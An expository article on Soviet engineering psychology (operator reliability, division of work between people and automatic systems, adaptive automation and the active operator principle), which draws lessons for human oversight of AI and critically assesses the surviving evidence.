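# Soviet engineering psychology and the human oversight of AI

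## What was Soviet engineering psychology?

Soviet engineering psychology was a branch of applied psychology that studied people who control complex machines through displays and controls. It took shape in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and psychologists in allied countries such as Czechoslovakia also took it up. Its researchers worked with pilots, cosmonauts, radar crews and the staff of automated plants. They wanted to know which tasks to give the machine, how reliable the human operator was, and why people trusted automatic systems too much or too little. An automatic system here means control equipment that follows rules its designers fixed in advance.

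Soviet engineering psychologists studied the operator, someone who controls or supervises a technical system through displays and controls and has no direct contact with the process. A radar crew member who sees aircraft only as spots on a screen is an operator in this sense, but a lathe worker who sees and feels the metal is not. Someone who oversees an AI system, with the knowledge, authority and means to correct or stop it, has a broadly similar job, which is why this old literature is worth reading now. Whether its findings apply to AI depends first on what the psychologists did and how much of their evidence still exists to check.

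### Why the demand arose

In October 1965 the psychologist Boris Lomov and two officers, V. Ofitserov and V. Rubakhin, made the military case for engineering psychology in the Defence Ministry's monthly journal. The CIA finished an English translation, *Military Thought* (1966), within six months. The article began with the argument that a fighter pilot flying faster than sound, under heavy acceleration, had no time to take in tens of instruments, and that missile crews had very little time and a fixed programme to follow.

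They put the minimum human reaction time to signals in quick succession at about a quarter of a second. An aircraft flying at the speed of sound near sea level covers about 85 metres in that time. The sociologist of science Vladimir Konnov writes in *Engineering Psychology in the Cultural Context of the Soviet Science of the 1960s* (2020) that once weapons became this fast, psychological factors that shifted a reaction by a fraction of a second started to affect the result.

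The other problem was distance, because automation had put a control system between soldier and weapon. Radar operators never saw the targets they tracked, and operators at some missile installations saw neither the target nor the missile. They had to decode signals and restore information that had been lost or distorted by noise. Meanwhile, designers kept adding instruments. Lomov and his co-authors quoted three air force officers who wanted no more dials and complained that a pilot in a hurry sometimes could not find the right switch.

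Zinchenko and Panov, two founders of the field, argued in 1962 that forecasts that machines would soon replace people in control systems were premature. They also argued that the operator's work was a new kind of labour that needed its own study. This account of their argument comes from a later summary by a colleague, Smolyan (2017), in *Vladimir Zinchenko and the Making of the Industrial Psychology in the USSR*.

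### People and institutions

- 1960: D. Yu. Panov, who ran the theory department of the Research Institute for Automatic Equipment, hired a small group of psychologists under Vladimir Zinchenko. Their laboratory became the lead laboratory for the defence industries.
- 1963: Lomov, a Leningrad University psychologist, brought out the first edition of his book *Man and Technology*. With Alexei Leontiev, the leading psychologist in Moscow, he also published a first outline of what he later called the "anthropocentric", or human-centred, approach.
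- 1964: Leningrad held its first conference on engineering psychology in June. NASA had the papers in English by the following May, as Lomov's *Problems of engineering psychology* (1965).
- 1969: M. A. Kotik turned three years of lectures at Tartu, in Soviet Estonia, into a student textbook, *Fundamentals of Engineering Psychology* (1969). Zinchenko took charge of a new ergonomics department at the state institute for industrial design, and a year later of a new chair at Moscow University.
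- 1971: N. D. Zavalova and V. A. Ponomarenko, who studied pilots, published with Lomov the active operator principle, the rule that an operator should keep part of the control work during normal running. In December the Academy of Sciences founded an Institute of Psychology, with Lomov as director.
- 1972–1973: V. A. Popov's laboratory at the new institute began work on pilots and cosmonauts, and Lomov and Rubakhin, his co-author from 1965, added a unit for engineering psychology.

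Accounts of the field's origin differ depending on who wrote them. Smolyan, who wrote a popular booklet with Zinchenko in 1965, traces it to Zinchenko's laboratory. Bodrov, Dikaya and Zhuravlev, writing from the institute that Lomov built, credit him with defining the field's aims and problems in *Main Directions and Results of Engineering-Psychology Research at the Institute of Psychology*. Both accounts are affectionate. *A Brief History of Post-War Soviet Engineering Psychology and Ergonomics in Persons* gives a less personal account, in which the field grew out of the organised effort to build guided weapons and local schools formed around strong leaders.

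### Work as goal-directed action

Most of these psychologists started from activity theory. Sergei Rubinstein worked out its components in the 1930s and 1940s, and Leontiev gave his own version in the mid-1940s. *Man–technology interaction* (Nosulenko, Barabanshikov and colleagues, 2005) explains that in Leontiev's version, a whole activity corresponds to a motive, each action within it to a goal, and the operations that carry out an action to the conditions of the moment.

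For example, a power station dispatcher's motive is to keep the city supplied with electricity. The goal of one action is to bring a second generator up to speed before the evening peak. The operations are the specific knob turns involved, which change if the generator is cold or a valve sticks, while the goal stays the same.

Activity theory mattered to engineers because it implied that the same needle reading would not always produce the same movement, as it should if work were a chain of signals and responses. A reading means one thing to a dispatcher who is starting a generator and another to one who is shutting it down, and a dispatcher's purpose also determines which needles they look at. Lomov wrote of a "motive–goal vector" that governs what people perceive, attend to and remember. He added that an organisation can give someone a requirement, but only that person can set the goal.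 A supervisor required to complete a checklist, for example, may be trying to find faults or just to finish the checklist.

Rubinstein had held that only human beings, not machines, engage in activity. Lomov's human-centred approach, in which the person organises the work and uses the machine as a tool, follows fairly directly from this view.

### The person as a "link"

Soviet cyberneticists, by contrast, described the operator as a component of the control system. Cybernetics, the general theory of control and communication in machines and living things, came from the United States, and Soviet ideologists campaigned against it before Khrushchev's government allowed it back. Gerovitch (2006), in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*, quotes specialists of the 1960s who called the cosmonaut a "living link" in the control system. They assigned this link a delay time, a reaction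 speed and a bandwidth, and discussed how well a person could serve as an amplifier or an integrator. Igor Poletaev, a leading cyberneticist, had written in 1958 that an operator does the job better the more the work resembles an automaton's. Spacecraft designers adopted this view, and the cosmonaut training manual made repetition the main method of training. Some cosmonauts came to resent this strict regulation and complained of "excessive algorithmization".

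The cyberneticists had a good reason to describe a person in terms of delay times rather than motives, since engineers can use only the former in calculations. But their description leaves out situations that no programme covers, in which the engineer needs the person to stop behaving like a component.

Lomov used both vocabularies, sometimes within a few pages. In the 1965 article he and his co-authors called man the "least accurate element" of a control system, and multiplied a person's chance of working without error by the chances for the equipment. Two pages later they praised man, though still as a component, calling him "the most universal and plastic link" because no programme binds him and he can react to the unexpected. Konnov (2022), in *The Discursive Practices of the Research Program of B. F. Lomov*, attributes this mix to Lomov writing for separate audiences in the 1960s, from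 party leaders to fellow psychologists, and tying his field to cybernetics while cybernetics was rising. A single article from those years is therefore weak evidence of what he believed.

The quarrel was also about who would run Soviet psychology. Leontiev had supervised the discipline from the Academy of Pedagogical Sciences, but the new institute put Lomov at the centre of the field. In *Boris Lomov's Systems Approach* (2022), which draws on archives and 26 interviews, Konnov describes Leontiev linking Lomov's "systems approach" to positivism at official meetings, a dangerous label because Soviet ideology classed positivism as reactionary. Lomov had to hold together laboratories whose methods had almost nothing in common, and a theory of systems and subsystems let each one carry on as before. He did not openly attack activity theory until 1981, two years after Leontiev's death, and nobody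 appears to have settled the dispute by experiment.

### The American debt

The name "engineering psychology" was a literal translation from English. Konnov counted the entries in the bibliography of the 1966 edition of *Man and Technology* and found that nearly half were foreign, mostly American. This was unusual in a discipline whose members took pride in their independence from the West. Lomov most often cited Alphonse Chapanis of Johns Hopkins University, known for aircraft control handles that pilots can tell apart by touch. Chapanis worked almost as a consultant, going from industry to industry looking for problems. Lomov seems to have taken him as a model. At the institute, Lomov sought contracts in so many fields that older colleagues disapproved.

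The 1965 article also relies on American examples. It cites foreign press reports that the US Air Force lost 300 to 400 pilots a year in accidents. Its example of success is a 26-million-dollar US programme that replaced some instrument readings with television images and removed many pilot errors. The article says that "not too much" had come of Soviet work so far.

This complicates any later comparison of Soviet and American research. When a Soviet psychologist and an American one agree about operators, they may have reached the same finding independently, or a psychologist in Leningrad may have repeated an American finding that then reappeared in English through a government translation. The only way to tell is to check the original experiment, which is often unavailable.

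### The information model

Zinchenko's main contribution was the concept of the information model, the set of displayed data that an operator sees in place of a process they cannot see. He made work with such models the subject of the whole field.

The control panel of Vostok, the spacecraft in which Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, is a small example. According to Gerovitch, it had 35 indicators and 4 switches. A cosmonaut could not inspect the engine directly, so he relied on the indicators and a radio link to the ground to know the state of his equipment. The panel could show him only faults that affected an indicator, and the people who chose the indicators therefore decided in advance which faults he could notice.

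In 1964 Zinchenko, Leontiev and Panov wrote that designers must not decide at will how much to display. Designers must take the amount from existing research on operators or run an experiment to find it. They admitted that in many cases the research did not exist.

Information theory measures a message by how improbable it was beforehand. A reading that could equally well have been any of eight values carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. This seemed to offer designers a shortcut, because if they knew how many bits a second a person can absorb, they could work out how much to show on the panel. Lomov and his co-authors had figures of 58 bits a second for recognising digits and 91 for letters, though they warned that the rate drops sharply once the task gets harder.

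By 1970 Zinchenko and K. I. Panin had concluded that measuring information in bits was not enough. In Smolyan's summary, they objected that the measure ignores the content of the display, the most dramatic side of the operator's work. Three bits about cabin temperature count the same as three bits about a failed engine. The measure also describes only the display, not the "operative image" the operator forms from it.

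### What the evidence can bear

Much of the work was secret. *Military Thought* had both an ordinary and a classified edition, and in 1969 it carried an article on the psychological screening of specialists. That article is available in English because the CIA (1976) obtained and translated it. Even the names of many of the first cosmonauts stayed secret for more than 25 years. The open literature therefore contains only what the censors allowed, and nobody outside the system knows how they decided.

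People did not always publish what they thought. In December 1968 General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw cosmonaut training, wrote a newspaper article calling the American Apollo 8 flight an unjustified risk. In his diary, however, he blamed Soviet designers for falling two or three years behind by automating their spacecraft too heavily. The findings of official inquiries could also be negotiated. After an emergency on the 1965 Voskhod 2 flight, the investigators agreed to drop their criticism of the spacecraft's design if their criticism of the crew was dropped too. Counts of "human errors" in Soviet reports may therefore be unreliable.

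The samples were small and unusual. The first cosmonaut group had only twenty members. There were more pilots to study, but doctors and instructors had already selected them, and they knew their machines. Results from such people may hold for other experts in tightly drilled jobs, but they are a poor guide to how an office worker reviews a machine's output between other duties.

Later readers learned of the main results through monographs, which often give conclusions without the raw data. For instance, Nosulenko and colleagues write that the active operator principle "proved to be most effective in the field of aviation", and cite publications from 1971 and 1986. A reader has to find those publications to look for the number of pilots or the size of the effect.

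Many English-speaking readers have had to rely on translations by the US government. Its Joint Publications Research Service published Akhutin and others' *Military human factors engineering* in 1972 and Ivanov-Muromskiy and others' 338-page *Operator Psychophysiology in Man-Machine Systems*, marked for official use only, in 1982. These translations are valuable but need to be read with care. The released text of the 1965 article, for example, gives the wavelengths of visible light in millimetres, a translation or scanning error that makes them wrong by a factor of a million. A reader would catch that mistake but would not notice a wrong reaction time.

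The surviving sources are good evidence of what these psychologists argued and recommended. They are fair evidence of an effect's direction, especially where several groups using different equipment report the same result, but weak evidence of its size. A percentage that appears only in a later summary, with no sample size, is not enough to support an argument by itself. The early sources contain little about computers. As late as 1974, the Czechoslovak psychologist Michal Stríženec wrote in *Man and Computer* that engineering psychology had so far produced only "desultory concepts" about them.

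## How should work be divided between a person and an automatic system?

Every designer of a control system has to decide which tasks go to the person and which to the machine. Engineers call this function allocation, and many have done it without any theory. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes two common habits. Some designers automate whatever the technology allows and leave people the rest. Others give each job to whichever is cheaper, a machine or an employee. Neither habit is based on what people are like, and an operator who is left with the remaining tasks may not know which duties are theirs. Psychologists wanted a better rule, and they were still arguing about it half a century after the first attempt.

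### Give each task to whoever does it better

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
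| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Soviet students learned a version of the same list from Kotik's 1969 textbook. He put a person's capacity at 20 to 30 bits a second and a machine's at hundreds or thousands of times more, and added that a machine does not forget its programme, tire or get distracted. A person, he wrote, can notice trends and indirect signs, find new ways to act, and hold the whole system together in all its possible states. His rule was to give each function to whichever does it better at the current stage of technology. He ended with the advice of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, to give people what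 is human and computers what belongs to machines. Hempel quotes the same advice in *Przedmiot i zakres projektowania układów „człowiek – obiekt techniczny”*, a Polish teaching text, and points out that it is difficult to work out which functions are which.

One of Kotik's own measurements shows how hard that is. He studied how accurately pilots read the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows how steeply an aircraft is banking. Its scale was marked only every 5 degrees, but pilots read it to within about 1.3 degrees. They read no other flight instrument that accurately, even those with finer scales. Kotik believed they had learned to read it this accurately because they have to hold the bank angle precisely. If he was right, a designer cannot treat accuracy in reading a dial as a fixed human property to compare with a machine's, because it depends on what the person is trying to do.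 The capacity figures are not fixed either. Those that Lomov and his co-authors gave in 1965 were two to four times Kotik's.

American critics reached a similar conclusion. According to Inagaki, Price and Sharit complained that Fitts's list was too general and had no numbers. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that a designer would need data for each context and that such data mostly do not exist. Inagaki adds that a person's advantage may not last through a shift, since people get tired and work worse under time pressure.

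### Jordan's objection

In 1963 another American, N. Jordan, argued against comparing people with machines at all. By Hempel's account, Jordan reasoned that to compare the two, a designer would have to describe both in the same terms, which would mean describing mathematically how the person performs the task. But a complete description of that kind would be an algorithm, and an engineer could build a machine to run it. So the more exactly the designer allowed for the "human factor", the less reason there would be to have a human. Jordan concluded that people and machines complement each other, and that designers should stop dividing functions between them and make each strengthen the other.

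The paradox proves less than it seems to. An engineer can measure how quickly and how often pilots notice a failing engine without knowing how they notice it. Those measurements allow a comparison with a warning light but are far from enough to replace the pilots. Jordan's argument does work against a designer who wants a formula that turns the operator's inputs into outputs, which is what the Soviet cyberneticists wanted from their "living link". Sheridan took a moderate position that seems right, which was to drop the contest between people and machines but keep the facts about what each does best.

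Complementarity also offers a designer very little practical guidance. In Hempel's text it has become one principle among several. Another is the old principle of advantage, and a third is that the person should get the tasks with the most responsibility. These principles can easily conflict. If a machine is better at a task on which lives depend, the machine should do it under the principle of advantage, but the person should do it under the principle of responsibility.

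### "From the person to the machine"

Leontiev and Lomov published their article *Man and Technology* in the same year as Jordan's. Golikov (2007) explains in *Concepts of Adaptive Automation and Approaches to People and Technology* that they were rejecting the engineers' machine-centred approach of the 1940s and 1950s. This approach treated the operator as a component, and psychologists called it going "from the machine to the person". Golikov credits the engineers with bringing exact methods into psychology and identifying some real human limits and advantages.

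Leontiev and Lomov wanted to go the other way, "from the person to the machine", and to make the operator's work the main thing that designers design. Hempel shows that in practice the two approaches differ in the order of design. A designer who allocates functions also plans the operator's work, but only after deciding what the machine will be, so the work has to fit the machine. In the human-centred approach, the designer plans the work first and then shapes the machine to suit it. The active operator principle of 1971 came from this approach.

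Hempel gives two reasons why designers seldom use this approach despite its good theoretical case. There is no single theory of operator activity to design from, and even with a perfect plan of the operator's work, the engineer would still have to build equipment to match. According to Golikov, systems engineers objected that the approach lost sight of the technical object and its requirements. A turbine, for example, can warm up only as fast as its metal can stand, however the operator's work is planned.

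### Machines that adjust to the operator

Fixed allocation also can't adapt as the work changes, whichever principle the designer uses. Inagaki's example is an airliner, which has to be steered both sideways and up and down. Pilots usually do both at take-off, may hand over the vertical part to the automatic system during the climb, often hand over both while cruising, and may take one back for the descent. If the designer had to assign each function permanently, there would be only four possible designs, and none would be practical.

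Several Soviet psychologists proposed machines that adjust to the operator during the work. Valery Venda, an engineer who had designed control-room displays for power units, ran the engineering psychology laboratory at the Institute of Psychology from 1975 to 1986. He called his goal "hybrid intelligence". In his view, someone working with a computer is in a hidden dialogue with its designers, who have fixed their knowledge in its programs and displays. He wanted the computer to collect data on how each operator solved each class of problem, then choose the advice, reference data and instructions that suited that person.

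Venda's computer would also gradually narrow the operator's choices if they took too long or made obvious errors, or if sensors showed that they were in a bad state. It could go as far as presenting a single ready-made backup procedure, or even removing the operator from control.

V. M. Akhutin made a similar proposal, in which the equipment would change its mode as the operator's physical condition changed. He described the person and the equipment as biological and technical elements in one control loop. One of the signals he proposed using was variation in the electrocardiogram. The automatic system would take over when the operator's condition got worse and return control when it improved.

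In 1988 G. V. Sukhodolsky proposed a synthesis in which person and machine would adapt to each other. He thought the machine could not do all the adjusting, because psychologists knew too little about particular kinds of work to tell engineers what to build, and because operators would need training for complex equipment in any case. He still regarded technology as a tool, but one that nobody could design in advance for every situation and every state of the worker. It would therefore have to adapt automatically, and selection and training would have to adapt the person.

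American engineers had come to the same idea by another route. William Rouse traced it to a 1974 project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, funded by the US Air Force. The researchers found that the pilot and computer sometimes chose courses of action that were each reasonable but incompatible. This led them to ask why a task should belong only to the pilot or only to the computer when either could do it acceptably. The field came to call this approach adaptive automation. It uses a set criterion, such as the operator's workload, to decide when to transfer a task between person and machine.

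Researchers often describe these arrangements with a scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. In Sheridan's simplified version it has ten levels:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.
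7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer chooses and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Golikov places Venda and Akhutin within the human-centred approach, which is a little odd, since their computers could remove the operator from control. Inagaki sees the same conflict in the Western work. Human-centred design is supposed to leave the person with final authority, but adaptive automation may need to give that authority to the computer, for example when the operator is in no state to judge. He thinks discussion alone cannot settle who should decide, and calls for mathematical models, simulations and experiments.

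### Golikov's three classes of technology

Golikov divided technology into three classes according to how much of its behaviour designers can predict. He complained that nearly everyone before him had written about "the man-machine system" as if all machines, from pumps to space stations, posed the same problem.

| Class | Examples | Who leads in operation | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
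| Automated system | Engine systems in aircraft and spacecraft; equipment for astronomy experiments on a space station | The designer, through the automatic system | The designer, by implication |
| Man-machine system | Spacecraft navigation, temperature control and life support | The operator | The designer for design, the operator for operation |
| Man-machine complex | Crewed spacecraft, space stations, power complexes, oil platforms, large ships | Designer and operator as equals | Both, equally |

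An automated system has a few similar main parts that work in steady conditions, so designers can write a full set of rules for them. The operator looks after minor parts that are hard to formalise. Golikov treats the operator as the designer's subordinate because the automatic equipment does most of the controlling and the designer wrote its rules.

A man-machine system has many different parts and works in both steady and changing conditions. Designers can automate much of its normal operation, but it has too many possible states for them to cover everything, so the operator chooses between modes. In abnormal conditions, the operator controls the system directly, because someone has to observe those conditions as they occur. The automatic equipment supplies information and helps the operator make decisions.

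A man-machine complex consists of several systems that affect one another in ways that nobody fully understands. Small disturbances can grow, and the complex can even break up into parts that run independently. Designers can automate the standard situations, but they cannot write rules for an unforeseen situation, meaning a state of the system that they did not plan for. The operator then has to work out what is happening, and devise and carry out a way to control it. This is the kind of work designers do, so Golikov concludes that operators and designers should share responsibility equally.

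A system of one class can contain systems of the others. A spacecraft as a whole belongs to the third class, while its engine system belongs to the first and its navigation to the second.

In a later paper on training control staff, Golikov supported this with an argument about sets. He argued that the situations designers planned for form closed sets, while the set of unforeseen situations is open, so it must be larger and therefore dominate. This does not follow, because an endless list of possible surprises can still be unlikely as a whole. Suppose that one surprise has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening on a given flight, the next 1 in 4,000, the next 1 in 8,000, and so on. A surprise will then happen on at most one flight in a thousand. It does follow from the set being open that designers can never finish the list, so someone has to be able to act without one. How much of an operator's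 training should go to such cases depends on how often they happen and how bad they are.

His practical advice does not depend on the set argument. He wanted designers, operators and ergonomists to keep looking for unforeseen situations together after a system enters service, by studying fault records and running simulations. He cited a Russian spaceflight specialist, V. G. Kravets, who wrote that mathematical simulation could reproduce several thousand spacecraft and ground-system faults, while physical models could reproduce only tens. Operators usually had little part in such studies.

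Equal responsibility for designers and operators is harder to justify. A designer may have years to analyse a problem that an operator has to solve in minutes. The operator also needs the power to act on the answer. Kostin (2011), in *Automation in Crewed Spaceflight*, notes that cosmonauts could not switch to backup control without permission from the ground, yet officials blamed them for failing to intervene. He argues that responsibility should go to whoever has the right to decide. Golikov does ask for operators to have all the information and every means of control, without which his scheme would mostly be a new way to blame them.

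### The case against adaptive automation

Golikov thought that designers of adaptive systems had Sheridan's scale in mind because computers were improving quickly, and that this reflected an abstract belief that computers could do anything. He objected that in something like a vehicle, a control system that moved up and down the scale's ten levels might be more complex and expensive than all the other systems together. This objection is somewhat weaker now that computing is cheaper, but somebody still has to check that every transition between levels is safe.

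His main objection, which concerns man-machine complexes, is that an operator in an unforeseen situation needs all the data and all the controls, so it makes no sense for a computer to ration them to keep the workload comfortable. In situations that designers had planned for, he wanted as much automation as possible, to free the operator from routine and keep them ready for the unforeseen ones. He allowed that an interface that adjusts to the person might be useful there. But he thought that wanting to make hard cases easier for the operator was a way of pretending they were simple.

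Anatoly Kostin, Golikov's colleague and co-author, illustrated the point with emergencies, which nearly always increase workload by bringing more information and harder problems. A system following the adaptive rule will then automate more and show the operator less. But the automatic equipment may be what has failed, and the operator needs more information to find out why. Kostin also doubted that anyone could measure workload well enough. Researchers used brain waves, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance, and put all of these on a single scale from low to high, which did not mark the boundary between reacting and thinking.

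These are good arguments against a crude adaptive system, but they are weaker against one that automates different functions to different degrees. Inagaki describes a scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) that sets a separate level of automation for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer using this scheme could increase the automation of some actions in an emergency and still show the crew everything.

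Inagaki also gives a case where more automation would have helped. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, were warned that they were about to hit the ground. They immediately applied full thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes, the wing panels that slow an aircraft. Inagaki argues that retracting them automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together. The crew had already decided what to do, and a machine could have performed the step they missed without taking any control away from them.

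### Kostin's mutual redundancy

Bodrov, Dikaya and Zhuravlev report that Golikov and Kostin both considered it extremely dangerous to try to remove people from control altogether. Kostin nevertheless kept one idea from the adaptive designers, that the machine should sometimes step in for a person who is stuck. He called his version mutual redundancy, because person and machine back each other up.

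The normal mode is semi-automatic control, in which the machine computes or assists and the person carries out the control actions. Fully automatic and fully manual control are backups. If equipment fails or an unforeseen situation arises, the operator reduces the level of automation. If the operator is stuck, the control system raises it without needing the operator's approval, which keeps the process steady while the operator thinks. When no automatic version of the task exists, the system switches to an emergency mode that replaces the original goal with safety alone.

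An adaptive system returns control to the person when the measured workload falls, but in Kostin's system only the operator can lower the level of automation again. Kostin also recognized that an operator inventing an unusual solution may look exactly like one who is lost, so he gave the operator the right to block the machine from intervening.

The system needs a way to detect that a person is stuck. Kostin used saccades, the quick jumps that the eyes make several times a second but much less often during hard thinking. He used his theory of mental regulation to derive five levels of difficulty, each with its own range of gaps between jumps, from up to a second at the lowest level to more than about eleven seconds at the highest. He thought routine flying should never need more than the third level, which ended at five seconds, so a longer gap would turn on the autopilot.

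He tried this on 14 engineers from the space industry, who each flew 15 to 20 runs on a computer flight simulator. The autopilot took over at least once for almost all of them. One engineer, flying at night, missed the airfield marker among the lights on the ground, turned the wrong way and stopped controlling the aircraft. The gap between eye movements reached 11.94 seconds, and the autopilot came on. Another banked too steeply in an unfamiliar aircraft, lost speed and set off the stall warning. The gap was 8.25 seconds, and the autopilot reduced the bank and removed the danger.

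The cases show that the mechanism can work. But Kostin did not compare them with flights that lacked the backup, so it is unknown how many crashes it prevented. He also did not count how often it interrupted pilots who were doing fine. His equipment could miss eye movements smaller than 1 to 1.5 degrees. Each missed movement would join two short gaps between movements into one long gap, which could make a busy pilot look stuck. His autopilot also only flew level, which is safe only if nothing is in the way.

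### What got beyond paper

Kostin tested only half of his principle. He took the other half, that a person can back up the machine, as already established by research on the active operator principle. In 2011 he wrote, without giving figures, that the active operator principle and the resulting preference for semi-automatic control had substantially improved the reliability of Soviet aircraft control.

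The rest of the evidence is weaker. Fitts's list collected facts but lacked the data it needed to serve as a design method. Jordan offered an argument, and Sukhodolsky's synthesis and Golikov's classes are also theoretical. Golikov's 2007 chapter describes no trial in which operators who shared responsibility equally with designers did better than operators who did not.

Venda's displays were used in real control rooms, but that doesn't show that his plan for a computer that removes the operator was practical. Kostin wrote in 2011 that adaptive allocation as a whole, including the work of Venda, Akhutin and Rouse, was far from practical use. Kostin had a competing proposal, so his judgement may be a little harsh. The US military did pursue adaptive allocation in a development programme called the Pilot's Associate, whose software was meant to assess the aircraft and its surroundings and help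 the pilot.

### One docking, three allocations

The disagreement is easier to see in the example of a Soyuz spacecraft approaching a space station. None of these authors worked through this example, so the allocations in the table are inferred from their rules.

| Task | Fitts | Leontiev and Lomov | Golikov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure distance and speed, calculate engine burns | Machine | Machine, as the cosmonaut's tool | Machine |
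| Steer during an ordinary approach | Machine | Cosmonaut, with the machine's help | Machine, as far as possible |
| Notice that something is wrong | Cosmonaut | Cosmonaut, who is already steering | Cosmonaut, with a decision-support system |
| Respond when a diagnostic program wrongly shuts down healthy thrusters | Cosmonaut, with whatever controls the designer left | Cosmonaut, with the controls already in hand | Cosmonaut, with all data and every control |

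Everyone assigns calculations to the machine and unusual faults to the cosmonaut. Kostin reports that false diagnoses like the one in the last row happened on real flights, and that backup equipment does not protect against them because the program will shut down the healthy backups too.

Fitts's rule assigns that emergency to the cosmonaut but does not ensure that they can do anything about it. Soviet designers created much the same problem by making automatic approach the standard mode and building manual control to replace particular functions that might fail. As a result, crews often lacked the means to complete the docking themselves. Both Golikov and the human-centred psychologists would have given the crew a full set of controls.

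They differ over who should control a docking approach when nothing goes wrong. Leontiev and Lomov would have the cosmonaut steer. Golikov would automate the approach to save the crew's effort for surprises, while Kostin, his co-author, made semi-automatic control the normal mode. Golikov's choice makes sense only if someone who has watched a hundred automatic dockings can still steer when one goes wrong. Zavalova, Lomov and Ponomarenko had already studied that question with pilots.

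## Does an operator have to stay active to take over when automation fails?

Zavalova, Lomov and Ponomarenko thought that an operator has to stay active to take over when automation fails. They published this idea as the active operator principle in 1971, in the Moscow journal *Voprosy psikhologii*. The US government had an English translation in 1972, titled *Principles of active operator and functional distribution between man and machine*.

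According to Nosulenko and colleagues, how well a person and a machine work together depends on how ready the person is to act. The operator must therefore be able to influence the process at any time, as well as observe it, and should do some of the controlling even when the automatic system could do it all. If the operator only watches, designers should expect serious mistakes when equipment fails, and should expect some operators to give up after partial failures that an active operator could have handled.

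The requirement that an operator be able to act is modest, and a pilot with folded arms and a disconnect button within reach meets it. Requiring the operator to do part of the work during normal running is much stronger, and this requirement led the three psychologists to prefer mixed or semi-automatic control to full automation. That preference has a drawback, because automatic equipment is often more accurate than a person and does not tire. To justify it, the evidence has to show that people who do some of the routine work take over better than people who only watch, not just that taking over is hard.

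### How watching leads to a late takeover

In a takeover, an operator who has been watching an automatic system starts controlling the process. An autopilot that starts to drift off course during a landing can illustrate the steps in the Soviet explanation of why takeovers go wrong.

1. **Passive watching.** Pilots on autopilot looked over their instruments in much the same way as pilots flying by hand. But a pilot flying by hand needs each reading to decide the next movement of the controls, while a pilot on autopilot has no immediate use for it.
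2. **Loss of readiness.** The pilot stops keeping up a full mental picture of the flight and comes to assume that the automatic system has everything in hand.
3. **Late detection.** The aircraft leaves its path while every instrument needed to see this is working and in view.
4. **Search.** The pilot now has to work out what has failed. The signals are usually incomplete and may contradict one another, and the pilot seldom remembers a similar case. So the pilot has to guess, check the guess and perhaps drop it. When experimenters staged engine failures, many pilots understood the situation correctly only after trial and error, which made the flight more difficult still.
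5. **Action under time pressure.** Every second spent on noticing and searching is a second less for acting. The pilot intervenes late, and the first movements may be confused.

Delays matter most near the ground. A typical airliner on final approach descends about 3.5 metres per second, so a pilot who took 30 to 80 seconds to notice a deviation, as some did in the Soviet flights, would descend about 105 to 280 metres in that time.

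The psychologists recorded where pilots looked and how long they took to notice a deviation. They inferred the loss of readiness from these delays, the pilots' mistakes, interviews and questionnaires. But a pilot might also notice a deviation late for another reason, such as being busy with the radio.

### The flight and simulator experiments

Zavalova and her colleagues studied manual control, automatic control and a semi-automatic mode that used a director display. In director mode, an onboard computer works out the correction and shows it with a pair of needles, and the pilot moves the controls to bring the needles back to the centre.

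| Mode | What the pilot does | What the experimenters found |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads the instruments, decides and moves the controls | In a simulator, pilots noticed some important deviations in a tenth of the time they took in automatic mode |
| Director (semi-automatic) | Moves the controls as the needles direct | Pilots looked at the director instruments 65% of the time, even after coming out of cloud at 100 metres |
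| Automatic | Watches, and takes over if necessary | Pilots missed deviations for about 30–80 seconds during landing, and for about 160 seconds on long, quiet flights |

Pilots flying by hand noticed the deviations sooner than those on autopilot, even though they had more to do. This is the best single piece of evidence for the principle, and it counts against the natural assumption that a pilot with less work will have more attention to spare for faults.

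All these figures come from a 2005 account by Nosulenko and colleagues, which relies mainly on a 1986 book by Zavalova, Lomov and Ponomarenko. The account doesn't give the number of pilots, their experience, or how many of them made errors. It mentions failures of the autopilot and false commands from the director's computer, but doesn't list which failures the experimenters used in which mode or whether a lamp or alarm announced them. It also gives no separate times for noticing a failure and for regaining control. The direction of the effect is credible, but the figure of ten is not well enough documented to base a cockpit design on.

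Ponomarenko was still defending the principle 45 years later. In *Methodological and Theoretical Premises of Psychological Research on Flight Work*, Gander, Vorona, Ponomarenko and colleagues (2016) name the active operator among the main concepts of the Russian air force's centre for aviation medicine. They write that experiments support the theories behind research on flight work, but they give no data for the active operator principle. They do cite more than 400 experimental flights in a dispute about how the artificial horizon should show banking.

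### Moving the controls is not enough

The director results make it hard to turn the principle into a rule for semi-automatic control. Pilots in director mode were very busy with manual control and flew very accurately in bad weather. But when the experimenters simulated faults in the director, they found that these pilots understood the flight less well than pilots who flew without it.

A pilot flying without a flight director tries to keep the aircraft at the right height, speed and heading, and can do this in several ways. The director changes the pilot's goal to keeping its needles centred. The needles show what to do next but not where the aircraft is, and pilots often forgot to check its position. Nosulenko and colleagues conclude that the command signal makes the pilot and aircraft together more efficient but makes the pilot less reliable. If the director fails, the pilot may go on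 carefully following a wrong command.

Mixed control had a similar weakness on long automatic flights. On some of these flights the autopilot did not control speed, and pilots forgot to control it themselves. They had come to think of the aircraft as flying itself, even though they still had one manual task.

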